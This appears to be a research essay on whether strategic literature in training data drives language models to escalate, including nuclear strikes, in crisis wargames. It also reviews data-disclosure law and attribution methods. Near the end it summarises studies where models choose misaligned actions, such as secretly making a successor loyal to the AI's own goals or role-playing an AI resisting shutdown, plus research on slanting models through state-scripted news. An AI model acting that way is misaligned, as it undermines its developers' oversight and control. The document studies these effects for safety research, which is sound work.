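This is recognizably an argument for preventive war, but a poor one by the standards of classic writing on strategy. A strategist would first ask whether Purple could strike back, and the published excerpt doesn't mention retaliation. Much of the wording also comes from the prompt. GPT-3.5 planned to increase Red's "military capacities," engage in "defense and security cooperation" and execute a "full nuclear attack," and all three phrases appear in the names of the actions it could choose from.

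Two other models in the simulation used similar language to explain milder moves. After Orange attacked Purple, GPT-4, playing Green, sought an alliance with Blue because Blue's military strength could "serve as a deterrent against Orange." It also built up its forces, negotiated a trade agreement and condemned the attack. Claude 2.0, playing Purple, said it wanted to de-escalate tensions over an alleged cyberattack, and increased its military capacity on the same turn.

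GPT-4-Base, the base model, explained one full nuclear attack by writing that many countries have nuclear weapons, that some people want to disarm and that others like to posture. The explanation ended with "We have it! Let's use it." It includes no opponent, threat or aim, so it contains no doctrine, and it reads more like an internet forum comment than like Kahn. Rivera and colleagues list three of the base model's rationales for full nuclear attacks, and none contains a strategic argument. They picked these examples because they were worrying, so the others may differ. Still, a base model should be the closest to its training text, and under the corpus hypothesis there is no reason to expect its explanations to be less doctrinal than GPT-3.5's.

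Fiction also appeared in the base model's rationales. The *Star Wars* text mentioned earlier includes the stolen plans for the Death Star, a space station that can destroy a planet. The model must have learned this from its training text, because nothing in the prompt concerns *Star Wars*. Yet its nation, Orange, then sought a defense agreement and peace negotiations with Blue. In another rationale, the model addressed "Morpheus," presumably the character in *The Matrix*, and said the best course was to increase tensions with Purple, but then chose international arbitration with that nation. These are the clearest cases of training text resurfacing in the simulation, and in both the model followed material from a violent film with a peaceful move.

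### Payne's counts

Payne counted how often his three models used ideas associated with Schelling. One of these ideas is commitment, which covers the ways a leader can make a threat or promise believable, such as giving up the option of backing out.

| | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games with explicit commitment reasoning | 85% | 71% | 62% |
| References to credibility per game | 9.2 | 6.8 | 4.1 |
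| Turns that treat unpredictability as a strategy | 14% | 29% | 0% |
| Sides that crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |

GPT-5.2 played longer games than the others, so the gap in references to credibility is wider per turn than in the raw totals. Payne's totals for the models' forecasts suggest that GPT-5.2's games averaged about 20 turns, Claude's 14 and Gemini's 13. That makes roughly 0.7 references per turn for Claude, 0.5 for Gemini and 0.2 for GPT-5.2.

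The three models rank in the same order on commitment, credibility and tactical nuclear use, but this is weak evidence for the corpus hypothesis. A proponent could argue that the model that reasoned most like Schelling was also the most willing to use nuclear weapons, but with only three models, two unrelated rankings will match one time in six. The gap in commitment reasoning between Claude and GPT-5.2 is only about three games. Cause and effect may also run the other way, because a model that is planning a strike has more threats to explain.

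Payne gives these counts only for the tournament as a whole. Separate counts for games with and without a deadline would help, because GPT-5.2 escalated much further under deadlines. If it mentioned credibility equally often in both kinds of game, those mentions could hardly explain the difference.

### What the prompts supplied

Many of the echoes repeat wording from Payne's own prompts. He acknowledges that the prompts mention "escalation control" and "action rung," and the menu of moves came from Kahn. Before every move, a model also had to judge its opponent's "immediate credibility" (whether its signals matched its actions) and "resolve credibility" (whether it followed through on threats). State Alpha's profile lists credibility first among the president's concerns. With these instructions, any competent player would write about credibility, whatever it had read in training.

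The profiles use the names of real doctrines. Alpha follows "flexible response," the Kennedy administration's term for having options between surrender and all-out nuclear war. Beta threatens "massive retaliation," a phrase from the Eisenhower years. Some rationales repeat the prompts almost word for word.

| Payne's prompt | Rationale |
|---|---|
| Beta's premier decides in a style that is "intuitive with bravado" | Gemini refers to "my own 'intuitive with bravado' style" |
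| For the declining power, "defeat would signal terminal decline" | Claude writes that appearing weak "would signal terminal decline" |
| A model that matches or exceeds its forecast of the opponent's move must "explain risk acceptance" | Claude writes, "I am willing to accept the high risk of escalation" |

Payne takes the last of these rationales as a sign that Claude is willing to escalate if winning requires it. That may be right, but Claude was also prompted to make a statement of this kind.

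He also reports that the phrase "this opportunity may not come again" represents reasoning found in every game about a shift of power between the two states. He counts this as support for the theory that states act before a favorable moment passes. But Claude was citing its briefing when it wrote that "the scenario explicitly states this opportunity may not come again." A phrase repeated from the briefing is weak evidence both for a theory of how states behave and for the claim that the model learned the theory from books.

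The figures for unpredictability have a similar problem. In his profile of Beta's premier, Payne lists "unpredictable" as the first trait and says the premier's behavior keeps adversaries guessing. Gemini wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was "a tool, not just a trait." Payne says remarks like this could come straight from Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966), but they could also come from the profile. (One of the examples he introduces as Gemini's is from a game between two copies of Claude.) Something besides the profile must also affect how readily a model takes up the idea, because all three models played Beta in several games and GPT-5.2 almost never treated unpredictability as a strategy.

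Some of the strategic language in the rationales doesn't come from the prompts. After an accidental escalation, GPT-5.2 wrote of a "'madman' window" in which its opponent might think it capable of anything, and Gemini wrote of a plan to exploit a "madman" image in the same way. The term recalls President Nixon's idea of frightening opponents by seeming irrational, and it doesn't appear in the profiles or scenarios that Payne published. Claude wrote of a "classic security dilemma spiral," which is Jervis's subject. The models must have learned these expressions in training. This confirms that they have picked up some strategic theory, which is consistent with both rival explanations.

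Payne suggests that the models worked out some of their Kahn-like reasoning "from the situation at hand" rather than taking it all from Kahn. They discussed thresholds and the advantages of small steps over large jumps, although the prompts included no lessons about either. Kahn arrived at his ideas by thinking about the same kind of crisis, so if Payne is right, a model could reproduce part of Kahn's argument without having learned it from him.

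Payne also rejects the charge that his Cold War setting steered the models. He argues that the setting can't have dictated their moves, because they received the same profiles and played very differently. This is a fair point about the moves, but models that play differently can still repeat the same words from a prompt.

### The same words for restraint

The language of deterrence doesn't determine which move a model chooses. In the long game between two copies of GPT-5.2, one copy wrote that answering with force would "risk entering a ladder" on which the opponent would be readier to absorb losses. It gave its aim as preserving its credibility with its allies while "keeping nuclear thresholds distant." Credibility, the ladder and the nuclear threshold are strategists' terms, and here they all serve as arguments for holding back, whatever caused the restraint.

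Claude used Jervis's idea of a spiral to support opposite moves. In one game against Gemini, it wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for the start of an attack, and de-escalated. In a game against itself, it described "an extremely dangerous escalatory spiral" and then ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, writing that backing down would show its rivals that "sustained pressure can defeat my resolve."

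Touchent also reports that Gemini Pro 3.1, working in Japanese, usually declined to launch in the scenario where Alpha is already winning. In one rationale it wrote that "deterrence through conventional force is sufficient." Models can also reach the same decision while giving different reasons. Claude Sonnet held back in both French and Japanese, but it called a launch excessive or disproportionate in 80 percent of its French rationales and focused on the human toll in half of its Japanese ones.

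Touchent's results suggest, though, that vocabulary can matter. When Sonnet played the same scenario in English, its reasoning included moral vocabulary, such as references to civilians or excessive force, in 13 of 30 runs. It launched in one of those 13 runs and in 11 of the other 17. The prompt contained no such words, so Sonnet's use of them is more informative than the references to credibility in Payne's games, which the prompts invited.

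The difference still doesn't show that the moral words caused the restraint. Sonnet wrote its reasoning and its decision together, so it might have already been likely to decide against a launch and used moral terms to justify that choice. Touchent also compiled the word list after reading the rationales, which can make a pattern look stronger than it is.

Nobody appears to have made the same comparison for the language of deterrence. Payne has published his full results, so other researchers could check whether models made more severe moves on turns when they wrote more about commitment. They would have to compare turns by the same model in similar positions, because a player whose opponent has just made a nuclear threat has good reason both to discuss credibility and to escalate.

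### Words, reasoning and preferences

Strategic writing could give a model words, ways of reasoning or a preference for certain moves. A model can easily pick up words such as "rung" and "resolve," and a prompt can supply them. Learning a way of reasoning is harder because the model has to apply an argument correctly to new events. Claude did this when it wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated retreats undermined its threats.

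Neither ability requires a preference for escalation. GPT-5.2 had both but usually showed restraint when it had no deadline. The corpus hypothesis is about preferences, but doctrinal language in a rationale is only evidence of the words a model uses and sometimes of how it reasons.

An experimenter could test for a preference by giving a model a situation in which the same argument supports two moves. For instance, a model playing a national leader could show that it keeps its word either by honoring a promise to withdraw once the other side has withdrawn or by carrying out a threat to strike. If the model would gain equally from both moves, writes about credibility every time, and nearly always chooses the strike, it has a preference that its argument doesn't explain.

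### How much an echo is worth

The value of an echo as evidence depends on how much more likely it is under one explanation than under the other. Suppose, for simplicity, that either the corpus or the game causes the escalation. Bayes' rule then gives:

P(corpus | echo) / P(game | echo) = [P(corpus) / P(game)] × [P(echo | corpus) / P(echo | game)]

The last factor is the likelihood ratio. Suppose echoes appear with probability 0.95 if the corpus causes the escalation and 0.90 if the game does. These figures are invented, but the second should be high because any player in a contest of threats has to consider which threats to believe. The ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, so someone who began with even odds should raise the probability of the corpus explanation from 50 percent to about 51 percent.

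Payne's models produced about 780,000 words of reasoning, but the echoes in it aren't independent pieces of evidence. The same few models wrote them all in answer to similar prompts, and a model that has mentioned credibility on one turn is likely to mention it again on the next. Fifty independent echoes, each with a ratio of 1.06, would raise the probability from 50 to about 94 percent, but with echoes this closely related, the fiftieth adds almost nothing to the first.

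Rarer echoes would be more telling, as a few more invented figures show.

| Observation | Probability if the corpus is the cause | Probability if the game is the cause | Corpus explanation, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rationale mentions credibility | 0.95 | 0.90 | 51% |
| It repeats a passage from a strategist word for word | 0.04 | 0.02 | 67% |
| It relies on doctrine that doesn't fit the scenario, and the move follows from it | 0.30 | 0.05 | 86% |

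A verbatim passage from Kahn in a model's rationale would leave little doubt about where the words came from. It would be weaker evidence of why the model made the move, because a model trained on Kahn can quote him even when the scoring rules make it escalate. The *Star Wars* rationale shows that a model can recite a passage that has little to do with the move that follows.

An error that a model shares with a particular group of writers would be better evidence. In the late 1950s, many American commentators wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, a supposed "missile gap". State Alpha resembles the United States of those years, but its briefing gives it 1,944 warheads to Beta's 347. If a model playing Alpha escalated in order to close a missile gap, it would be following that commentary rather than its briefing.

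Doctrine can also fail to fit the scenario. In Touchent's game, only Alpha has nuclear weapons, so a warning about mutual destruction would make no sense. In the English rationale that Touchent quotes, Sonnet recommended a nuclear strike but used no language of deterrence. It wrote that Beta could not retaliate and called a launch the "dominant strategy," a term from game theory. The prompt had described the exercise as a game theory simulation.

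### Reciting history

League and Dawson provide the strongest sign so far that training text can be the source of a model's move, and not just of the words it uses to explain the move. In their Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A player judging each situation on its merits would invade in some games and not in others, and might pick a different year. A player trying to win would also have good reason to avoid the invasion, since the real one ended in disaster. The most natural explanation is that the models were following the history they had learned.

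League and Dawson describe their testing as limited and don't say how many games they played. Even a few games could make luck an unlikely explanation. If the strategic situation alone gave France a 20 percent chance of invading in 1812 (an invented figure), France would invade that year in four games in a row only once in 625 times. The content of the prompts matters more than the number of games, because real countries and dates may have led the models to reproduce history, and a briefing that emphasized French grievances against Russia could have encouraged an invasion by itself.

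League and Dawson connect their result to *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), a study of how well models cope when an experimenter changes the usual assumptions of a task. *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) describes the design in general terms. A task turns an input x into an output y under a set of background assumptions w:

y = f_w(x)

The experimenter keeps the task and the input but replaces the usual assumptions with counterfactual ones. For example, 35 + 46 is 81 in base ten but 82 in base nine, where the digits stop at 8 and "10" means nine. A person who understands how to carry digits can solve both problems, but one who has only memorized sums will probably answer 81 both times.

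The study used 11 such tasks to test GPT-4, Claude and Google's PaLM-2. All of them did substantially worse under the unusual assumptions, even when they wrote out their reasoning first. They usually did better than chance, so they had some general ability. The experimenters separately checked whether the models understood the changed assumptions, and GPT-4 usually did well on this check. Its failures therefore came more from difficulty applying the new rules than from misunderstanding them.

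A model could fail in the same way in a wargame. It might correctly state that Russia is France's ally in this game and still order the invasion it knows from history. The study dates from 2023, and newer models may handle unusual assumptions better, but League and Dawson's games suggest the problem had not disappeared.

Recitation supports one part of the corpus hypothesis, that models draw on what they have read when they play games. But reciting history doesn't explain the nuclear strikes in Payne's tournament, because no past nuclear crisis included one. His two states resemble the rivals in the Cuban missile crisis. A model reciting the history of that crisis would have offered a trade and withdrawn its missiles, but none of his models ever made a concession. If the models were reciting anything, they were reciting theory or fiction rather than history.

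League and Dawson propose looking for the point where models stop reciting history and start reasoning. Researchers would start with a scenario that matches the historical record exactly, then gradually move it away from the facts. They would also vary how much information the model gets about the state of the game, because League and Dawson expect detailed information to make a model more likely to depart from history.

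The Cuban missile crisis would suit this test well. The first version could follow the events of October 1962, the next could remove the American missiles in Turkey that Kennedy traded away, and later versions could change the countries and the decade. If a model settled the crisis peacefully in the first version but used nuclear weapons as the details changed, training text about the real outcome had probably prevented it from escalating in the first version.

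### Whether a rationale explains the move

All of this assumes that a rationale is related to the choice it accompanies, which may not be true. League and Dawson warn that models can misreport their reasoning. Rivera and colleagues note that a model's stated reason "is likely not an accurate predictor of why a choice was taken."

Payne tried to reduce the problem by giving each model its own assessment and forecast to read before it chose a move. That text could have influenced the choice. But in his outline of the last step, the action comes first and the private rationale comes last. If the models answered in that order, they wrote the rationale after choosing the action.

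The evidence on whether the models acted on their reasoning is mixed. Claude explained why it would threaten strategic war without waging it, and in 10 of the 14 sides it played, its highest move was that threat. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 often described its worsening position accurately but did little about it. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, models gave a short rationale with each answer. All five runs of an escalation prompt produced the same choice just 43 percent of the time, even though the runs differed only in the order of the options. A single rationale from such a prompt explains at most one of several answers the model might have given.

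An experimenter could test whether deterrence language affects a model's choice of move by editing the reasoning before the model acts. For example, the experimenter could remove every sentence about credibility and resolve from a completed assessment and have the model choose its move based on the rest. If the model still chose the nuclear strike about as often, the deterrence language had not been causing that choice.

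## Why closed training data blocks a direct test

A direct test of the corpus hypothesis would compare what a model was trained on with how it plays. Outsiders can't make that comparison for the models in Payne's tournament, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose their training data. Rivera and colleagues had the same problem in 2024, with little or no information about the training data and safeguards of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 was among the most escalatory of their models and GPT-4 among the least, and they wrote that this information would be especially relevant to explaining the difference.

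### What outsiders don't know about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average escalation score was about twice GPT-4's. The gap was nearly as wide when the game opened with an invasion (21.88 against 11.83). It was narrower after a cyberattack (17.79 against 11.83), where the margins of error barely overlap. OpenAI made both models, so something it did differently presumably explains the gap.

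OpenAI may have trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on different texts. If GPT-3.5's corpus contained more of Herman Kahn's writing and GPT-4's contained more diplomatic history, the two models would be a good example for the hypothesis that strategic writing in training data causes escalation. If the corpora were the same, the difference in the models' behavior would have to have another cause.

A list of titles wouldn't be enough for a direct test, because repetition matters too, and developers can train on some sources several times and others only once. Two models could have the same 500 strategy books on their lists even if OpenAI had trained one of them on those books four times as often as the other.

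Filtering could also matter, because developers remove text they consider toxic or badly written. A filter for violent language might delete a gory war story but keep Schelling's work, which discusses mass death in calm, orderly prose. If OpenAI filtered GPT-4's corpus more strictly, some of the model's restraint could come from its pretraining text, although an outsider would probably attribute it to RLHF.

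Synthetic text, which is written by other models, makes the effects of pretraining and post-training even harder to separate. When a developer includes a cautious chatbot's output in a new model's pretraining data, the new model picks up some of the caution the chatbot learned in post-training. This probably matters more for recent models than for the two in Rivera's study.

Outsiders also don't know what the raters rewarded in post-training, so Payne can't confirm his explanation of GPT-5.2's restraint. GPT-4 was the more capable model and may have understood the game better, a possibility that publishing the data would not rule out.

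The earlier formula for escalation, E = c − s, gave every model the same push c from the corpus. If the corpora differ too, the gap between two models becomes

E₁ − E₂ = (c₁ − c₂) + (s₂ − s₁)

In the neutral scenario, GPT-4 scored about 11 points lower on escalation than GPT-3.5. Three explanations fit these scores equally well. Differences in the training corpora could account for the whole gap, or differences in post-training could. GPT-4's corpus could also have pushed 5 points harder toward escalation than GPT-3.5's, while its post-training removed 16 points more.

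### What developers disclose

Developers describe their training data in the system cards they publish with new models. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic describes a "proprietary mix" of public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. Anthropic says it used deduplication and classification to clean and filter the data, but readers can't tell from the names of these methods which texts it removed. Google's card for Gemini 3, the family that includes one of the models in Payne's study, was no more helpful. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* calls the card's account of the training data very brief.

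Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) states that developers need not disclose the exact mix of sources or the individual works.

| What an outsider needs to know | What the EU template requires |
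|---|---|
| Which texts the developer included | Names of large public datasets and the most heavily scraped websites |
| How often each text was repeated | Nothing |
| What the developer filtered out | Steps taken to remove illegal content and respect copyright opt-outs |
| What synthetic text it added | Names of the models that wrote the text, if they are on the market |
| What post-training followed | The kinds of data used, in general terms |

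The disclosure requirements are weakest for the sources most likely to contain the strategic canon, which is mostly books still under copyright. If a developer licensed the books from a publisher, it only has to tick a box and say that the data was text. If it scanned printed copies, it only has to give a general description.

The developer gives the total amount of text as one of three ranges, and the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A collection of strategic writing with 500 million tokens, roughly 5,000 books, would make up half of the training data at the bottom of that range and 0.005 percent at the top.

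The developer must list the top 10 percent of websites by volume of text scraped. A list that included War on the Rocks would at least show that the training data contained some strategic writing. An entry for RAND's website would show less, because RAND also publishes on health care and schools. Neither entry would show how many pages the developer kept.

The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin assessed 38 training data summaries for *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), just after enforcement began in August 2026. No developer had named the specific websites it crawled. Most said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which version. The lab found a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol.

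The summaries for leading models are very general. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text data, in categories such as general web content, reference materials and source code. Anthropic (2026) says in its summary for Claude Opus 5 that its crawlers may see "most forms of publicly available online data." *On Escalation* could be in either corpus. Models on sale before August 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, which Payne used, don't need a summary until August 2027.

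California has had its own disclosure law since January 2026. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, describes early compliance as broad and vague. He also notes that neither law covers how a developer's crawler decides which pages to collect. Research suggests that crawlers can favor older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions. Much strategic writing fits that description, since it comes from American think tanks, universities and government departments. A crawler could therefore tilt a corpus toward deterrence theory without anyone intending it.

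*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rated 13 companies on how much they reveal, using 100 criteria. The average score fell from 58 points in 2024 to 41, though more than half of the criteria were new. Five criteria cover the properties of the training data, including which subject areas it spans. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google met none of the five. IBM met all of them, which means it described its data in enough detail for others to replicate it and gave a third party direct access.

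None of these disclosures would reveal the share of strategic writing in a leading model's training text. Full compliance with the EU template would not reveal it either, because the Commission deliberately left out the mix of sources. Someone with the kind of access available at IBM could count the strategic passages, but the best-known crisis simulations have not used IBM's models.

### What open models allow

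Many developers release a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, but not the text used to train it. Meta did this with Llama 2, so Rivera and colleagues could not have looked up what Llama-2-Chat was trained on either. Developers of fully open models also release the training data. The best-known examples are the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit. *Dolma* (2024) introduced an open corpus of three trillion tokens and a small model trained on it, OLMo-1B. The institute has since released larger models, including one with 32 billion parameters in 2025.

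Researchers can search such a corpus for crisis passages and count how many favor escalation and how many favor restraint. They can also run the base model and the post-trained model through the same game, knowing which data was added between them. The institute has published versions of some OLMo models from between the steps of post-training, so researchers could see whether nuclear strikes become rarer when the model is trained to follow instructions or only later, when it is trained on people's preferences. Meta's releases don't permit this comparison.

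### Matching a phrase to its source

An open corpus also allows training-data attribution, methods for estimating which training documents influenced a given output. The simplest approach is to search the corpus for wording that also appears in the output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this for OLMo models in real time.

Suppose an OLMo model playing State Alpha writes, "Alpha must restore the credibility of its deterrent before Beta moves." OLMoTrace looks for the longest runs of words in this sentence that appear verbatim in the training data. It probably won't find the whole sentence, but it may well find "restore the credibility of its deterrent." It then retrieves documents containing the phrase and ranks them with BM25, a standard search formula that gives higher scores to documents that share unusual words with the text.

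The search is fast because the tool uses an index called a suffix array. The index lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows, so all copies of a phrase are next to each other. Each comparison halves the part left to search, so searching a corpus of three trillion tokens takes only about 42 comparisons.

A match proves that the phrase was in the training data, but not that the model learned it from the document at the top of the list. Thousands of other documents may contain the same phrase, and a model can put common words together without copying anyone.

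A failure to match proves even less, because a small change of wording breaks an exact match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. It still did well with seven-token snippets, since few of them contained a new name. With snippets longer than 15 tokens, it fell 30 to 45 points behind a rival method on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranks. Crisis games similarly change the names used in strategic writing, replacing the United States and the Soviet Union with Alpha and Beta. A model could therefore follow one of Kahn's arguments closely without producing any text that the tool would match.

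Matching a model's output to training documents does little to explain its decisions. In a game with a menu of moves, the model states its move by copying a line such as "Execute full nuclear attack" from the prompt. Finding the same words in other documents would not show why it picked that line.

An outsider can check a closed model for memorized text by giving it the first lines of a chapter of *Arms and Influence* and seeing whether it continues word for word. Several pages of exact text would leave little doubt that the chapter was in the training data. If the model doesn't reproduce the text, the book may still have been in the training data, because models memorize only part of that data and developers train them not to reproduce copyrighted text.

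Recitation proves only that the developer included the book, not that the book affects how the model plays.

### Estimating a document's influence

Influence functions address a model's behavior more directly. They estimate how an output would change if one training document were given slightly more or less weight. The method comes from statistics and doesn't require retraining the model.

Training adjusts a model's parameters, θ, to make its average error on the training documents as small as possible. Giving document z a little more weight would move the parameters slightly in its favor, while the rest of the corpus would hold them back. The influence of z on some quantity f that the experimenter cares about is

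I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

L(z, θ) is the model's error on the document, and ∇L measures how that error changes with the parameters. The Hessian, H, measures how sharply the average error over the corpus rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. ∇f measures how f changes with the parameters. If I(z) is positive, giving the document more weight in training would raise f. Removing the document from a corpus of n documents changes f by about −I(z)/n.

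A toy model with one parameter shows how this works. Its corpus is 100 crisis stories, of which 60 end in a strike (z = 1) and 40 in a settlement (z = 0). The parameter θ is the model's estimate of how often crises end in strikes. Training minimizes the squared error ½(z − θ)², which gives θ = 0.6. Here H is 1 and f is θ itself, so the formula reduces to I(z) = z − 0.6, which is 0.4 for a story with a strike. Removing one such story should lower the estimate by 0.4/100, to 0.596. Retraining on the other 99 stories gives 59/99, which rounds to the same value.

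The choice of f decides whether the result concerns a phrase or a decision. If f is the probability that the model writes "credibility," the method finds documents that taught it to use the word. For a decision, f could be

f = log P(strike) − log P(withdraw)

measured at the point where the model picks its move. A document with a large positive influence would then be one that made a strike more likely relative to a withdrawal. The experimenter would have to include the rationale in the calculation too. If a strategist's book led the model to write an alarming assessment, and the assessment led it to strike, a measurement that treats the assessment as given would miss most of the book's effect.

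The largest difficulty for the corpus hypothesis is that it concerns a whole literature, and the formula, though accurate for small changes, can be badly wrong for large ones. In the toy model, the formula predicts that removing all 60 stories with strikes would lower the estimate by 60 × 0.004, to 0.36. The true answer is 0, because only settlements are left. Repeated ideas cause a related problem. If 10,000 documents teach that yielding invites further demands, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each gets a tiny score even if together they determine how the model plays.

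Language models also fit the method's assumptions poorly. Developers usually stop training before the error reaches its minimum. For a model with a billion parameters, H would have a billion times a billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Post-training then changes the parameters, so a score for the base model may not apply to the post-trained model.

Even so, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied influence functions to models of up to 52 billion parameters in 2023. When a model played a role, such as an AI that doesn't want to be shut down, the most influential documents were mostly examples or descriptions of similar behavior. The researchers took this as a sign that the model was imitating rather than planning. Models also play roles in crisis games, so the same analysis might show whether a simulated leader's nuclear strike was influenced more by thrillers or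 by Kahn's writing. But the analysis requires both the weights and the training data, which outsiders don't have for Claude, GPT or Gemini.

### How far an open model can stand in for a closed one

An open model may play too badly to be a useful substitute for a closed one. OLMo-1B scored 34.5 percent on a school science test where guessing would score about 25 percent. It could hardly keep track of eight nations over 14 turns. Larger open models do much better, but they too might misread the game, as GPT-4-Base sometimes did. A weak model might also lack a tendency that appears only in models able to follow a strategic argument.

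The corpora also contain different books. Those in *Dolma* come from Project Gutenberg, which mainly offers works whose American copyright has expired. OLMo-1B could therefore have been trained on all of Clausewitz's *On War*, but on Kahn and Schelling only as far as other people quoted or discussed them online. Closed developers have used newer books. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit that authors brought over its copies of their books. If an OLMo model did not escalate, a defender of the corpus hypothesis could reply that its training data lacked the strategic canon. If it did escalate, the canon in book form would not be necessary for escalation, although summaries and war stories might be enough to cause it.

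Post-training is another difference between open models and GPT-5.2. The Allen Institute publishes its post-training data, which makes its models easier to study, but OpenAI's raters may have rewarded quite different answers. Experiments on an open model could show that deterrence writing can change a decision, but finding out whether it did so in GPT-5.2 would require examining GPT-5.2 itself.

OpenAI could allow a direct test without publishing its corpus. An auditor could submit search terms and receive only the number of matching documents, or ask OpenAI to calculate how much a chosen set of books influenced a chosen move by the model. Copyright lawsuits give developers a reason to refuse, because an author's lawyers could learn from a count of matching passages that a particular book was in the corpus.

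## What happens when the training text is changed

Outsiders can't inspect the text used to train Claude, GPT or Gemini, but they can train their own model, change part of its training text and see how its behavior changes. Nobody appears to have done this with strategic writing and then had the models play a crisis game. But researchers have made similar changes to other kinds of text, and their results help to judge two parts of the corpus hypothesis: that models absorb a tendency from their training text, and that this tendency drives what they do.

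### Adding text about AI

Much of what people write about AI, from novels to safety research, describes systems that deceive their makers or grab power. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether such text makes models behave worse. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, and changed only the material about AI. They removed most discussion of AI from one corpus. They added 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic text, about 1 percent of the total, to each of two others. In this text, which imitates news articles, research papers, science fiction and other forms, AI systems face a high-stakes choice and either misbehave or behave well.

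The researchers then gave each model 4,174 situations with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The synthetic documents covered situations like 2,671 of these, but not like the other 1,503.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
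|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would score 50 percent, so the scores of 45 and 51 percent may reflect indifference as much as a learned preference for misbehavior. The fall to 9 percent is much stronger evidence of learning. The fall also carried over to questions without matching documents, so the model had learned more than the right answers to particular situations.

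If text about national leaders affects models in the same way as text about AI, adding accounts of restraint could do more than removing accounts of escalation. Many of the documents about well-behaved AI describe a system that considers a harmful action and rejects it. The equivalent for a crisis game would be an account of a leader who considers a strike and decides against it.

The benefit of adding good examples lasted through post-training, which used the same instruction tuning and preference training for all four models. When the researchers told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text made the misaligned choice 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model with added good examples. But the model with extra text about misbehaving AI was also better aligned than the ordinary one after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest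 that bad behavior may be easier to train away when a model has learned it more thoroughly. Extra writing on first strikes could therefore make a base model more escalatory but make it less escalatory after post-training.

Most of the safety examples in this post-training dealt with misuse and toxic language, not power-seeking or deception, so better-targeted examples might have closed the gap. The experiment also had only one training run per corpus, so its error bars reflect changes in prompt wording and the order of the two answers, not differences between training runs.

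### Training on state news

Panda and Reddie argue that governments fill the public record with statements of resolve and keep their doubts private. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, studied a comparable imbalance in China, where the government scripts some newspaper articles.

Researchers searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus, for text that overlapped heavily with news the state had scripted or selected. They found it in 1.64 percent of all documents and in up to 24 percent of those that mentioned particular leaders or institutions. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news website, so most of the text had spread elsewhere. Official statements about nuclear weapons probably spread in a similar way, through newspapers and analysts who quote them. A developer who excluded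 government websites would still include many of those statements.

To see what such text does to a model, the researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2, in a version with 13 billion parameters that had seen very little Chinese. They used up to 64,000 documents of one of three kinds:

- news articles scripted by the state
- other articles from state-controlled media, similar in topic, year and length
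- Chinese web pages of similar length

Every version then received the same post-training in English. Waight and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare each version's answers to 144 political prompts with those of a version that had skipped the extra pretraining. The version trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave the answer more favorable to China's government nearly 80 percent of the time, and 50 percent would mean no change. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favorable, but less so. Comparing the three kinds of text let the researchers separate the effect of the scripted news's slant from the effect of adding any Chinese text.

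This is good evidence that one-sided official text can change a model's statements about a government. It doesn't show that the model would act differently on that government's behalf. A model could describe a state's nuclear threats as credible and still advise the state's leader not to carry them out.

The strategic canon may also have a weaker effect than scripted news. Waight and colleagues expect institutions to influence models most when they produce a lot of text, phrase their key ideas consistently, and write in a language that is rare in the training data and mostly confined to one country. Official nuclear statements are often consistent, but the canon is largely in English and its authors disagree. The experimenters also added the scripted news at the end of pretraining, where it probably had more influence than in the middle of an ordinary corpus.

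### Removing a subject

Removing text can keep a model from learning facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out documents on weapons-related biology and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on the rest. The models did much worse on questions about this material, with no apparent loss on unrelated subjects. This gap persisted through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of such text. If filtering has the same effect on strategic knowledge, post-training on everyday conversations would not restore it by accident.

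The filtered models did well, however, when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Crisis game prompts can also supply what filtering removed. Payne's menu of moves, for example, contains much of Kahn's ladder.

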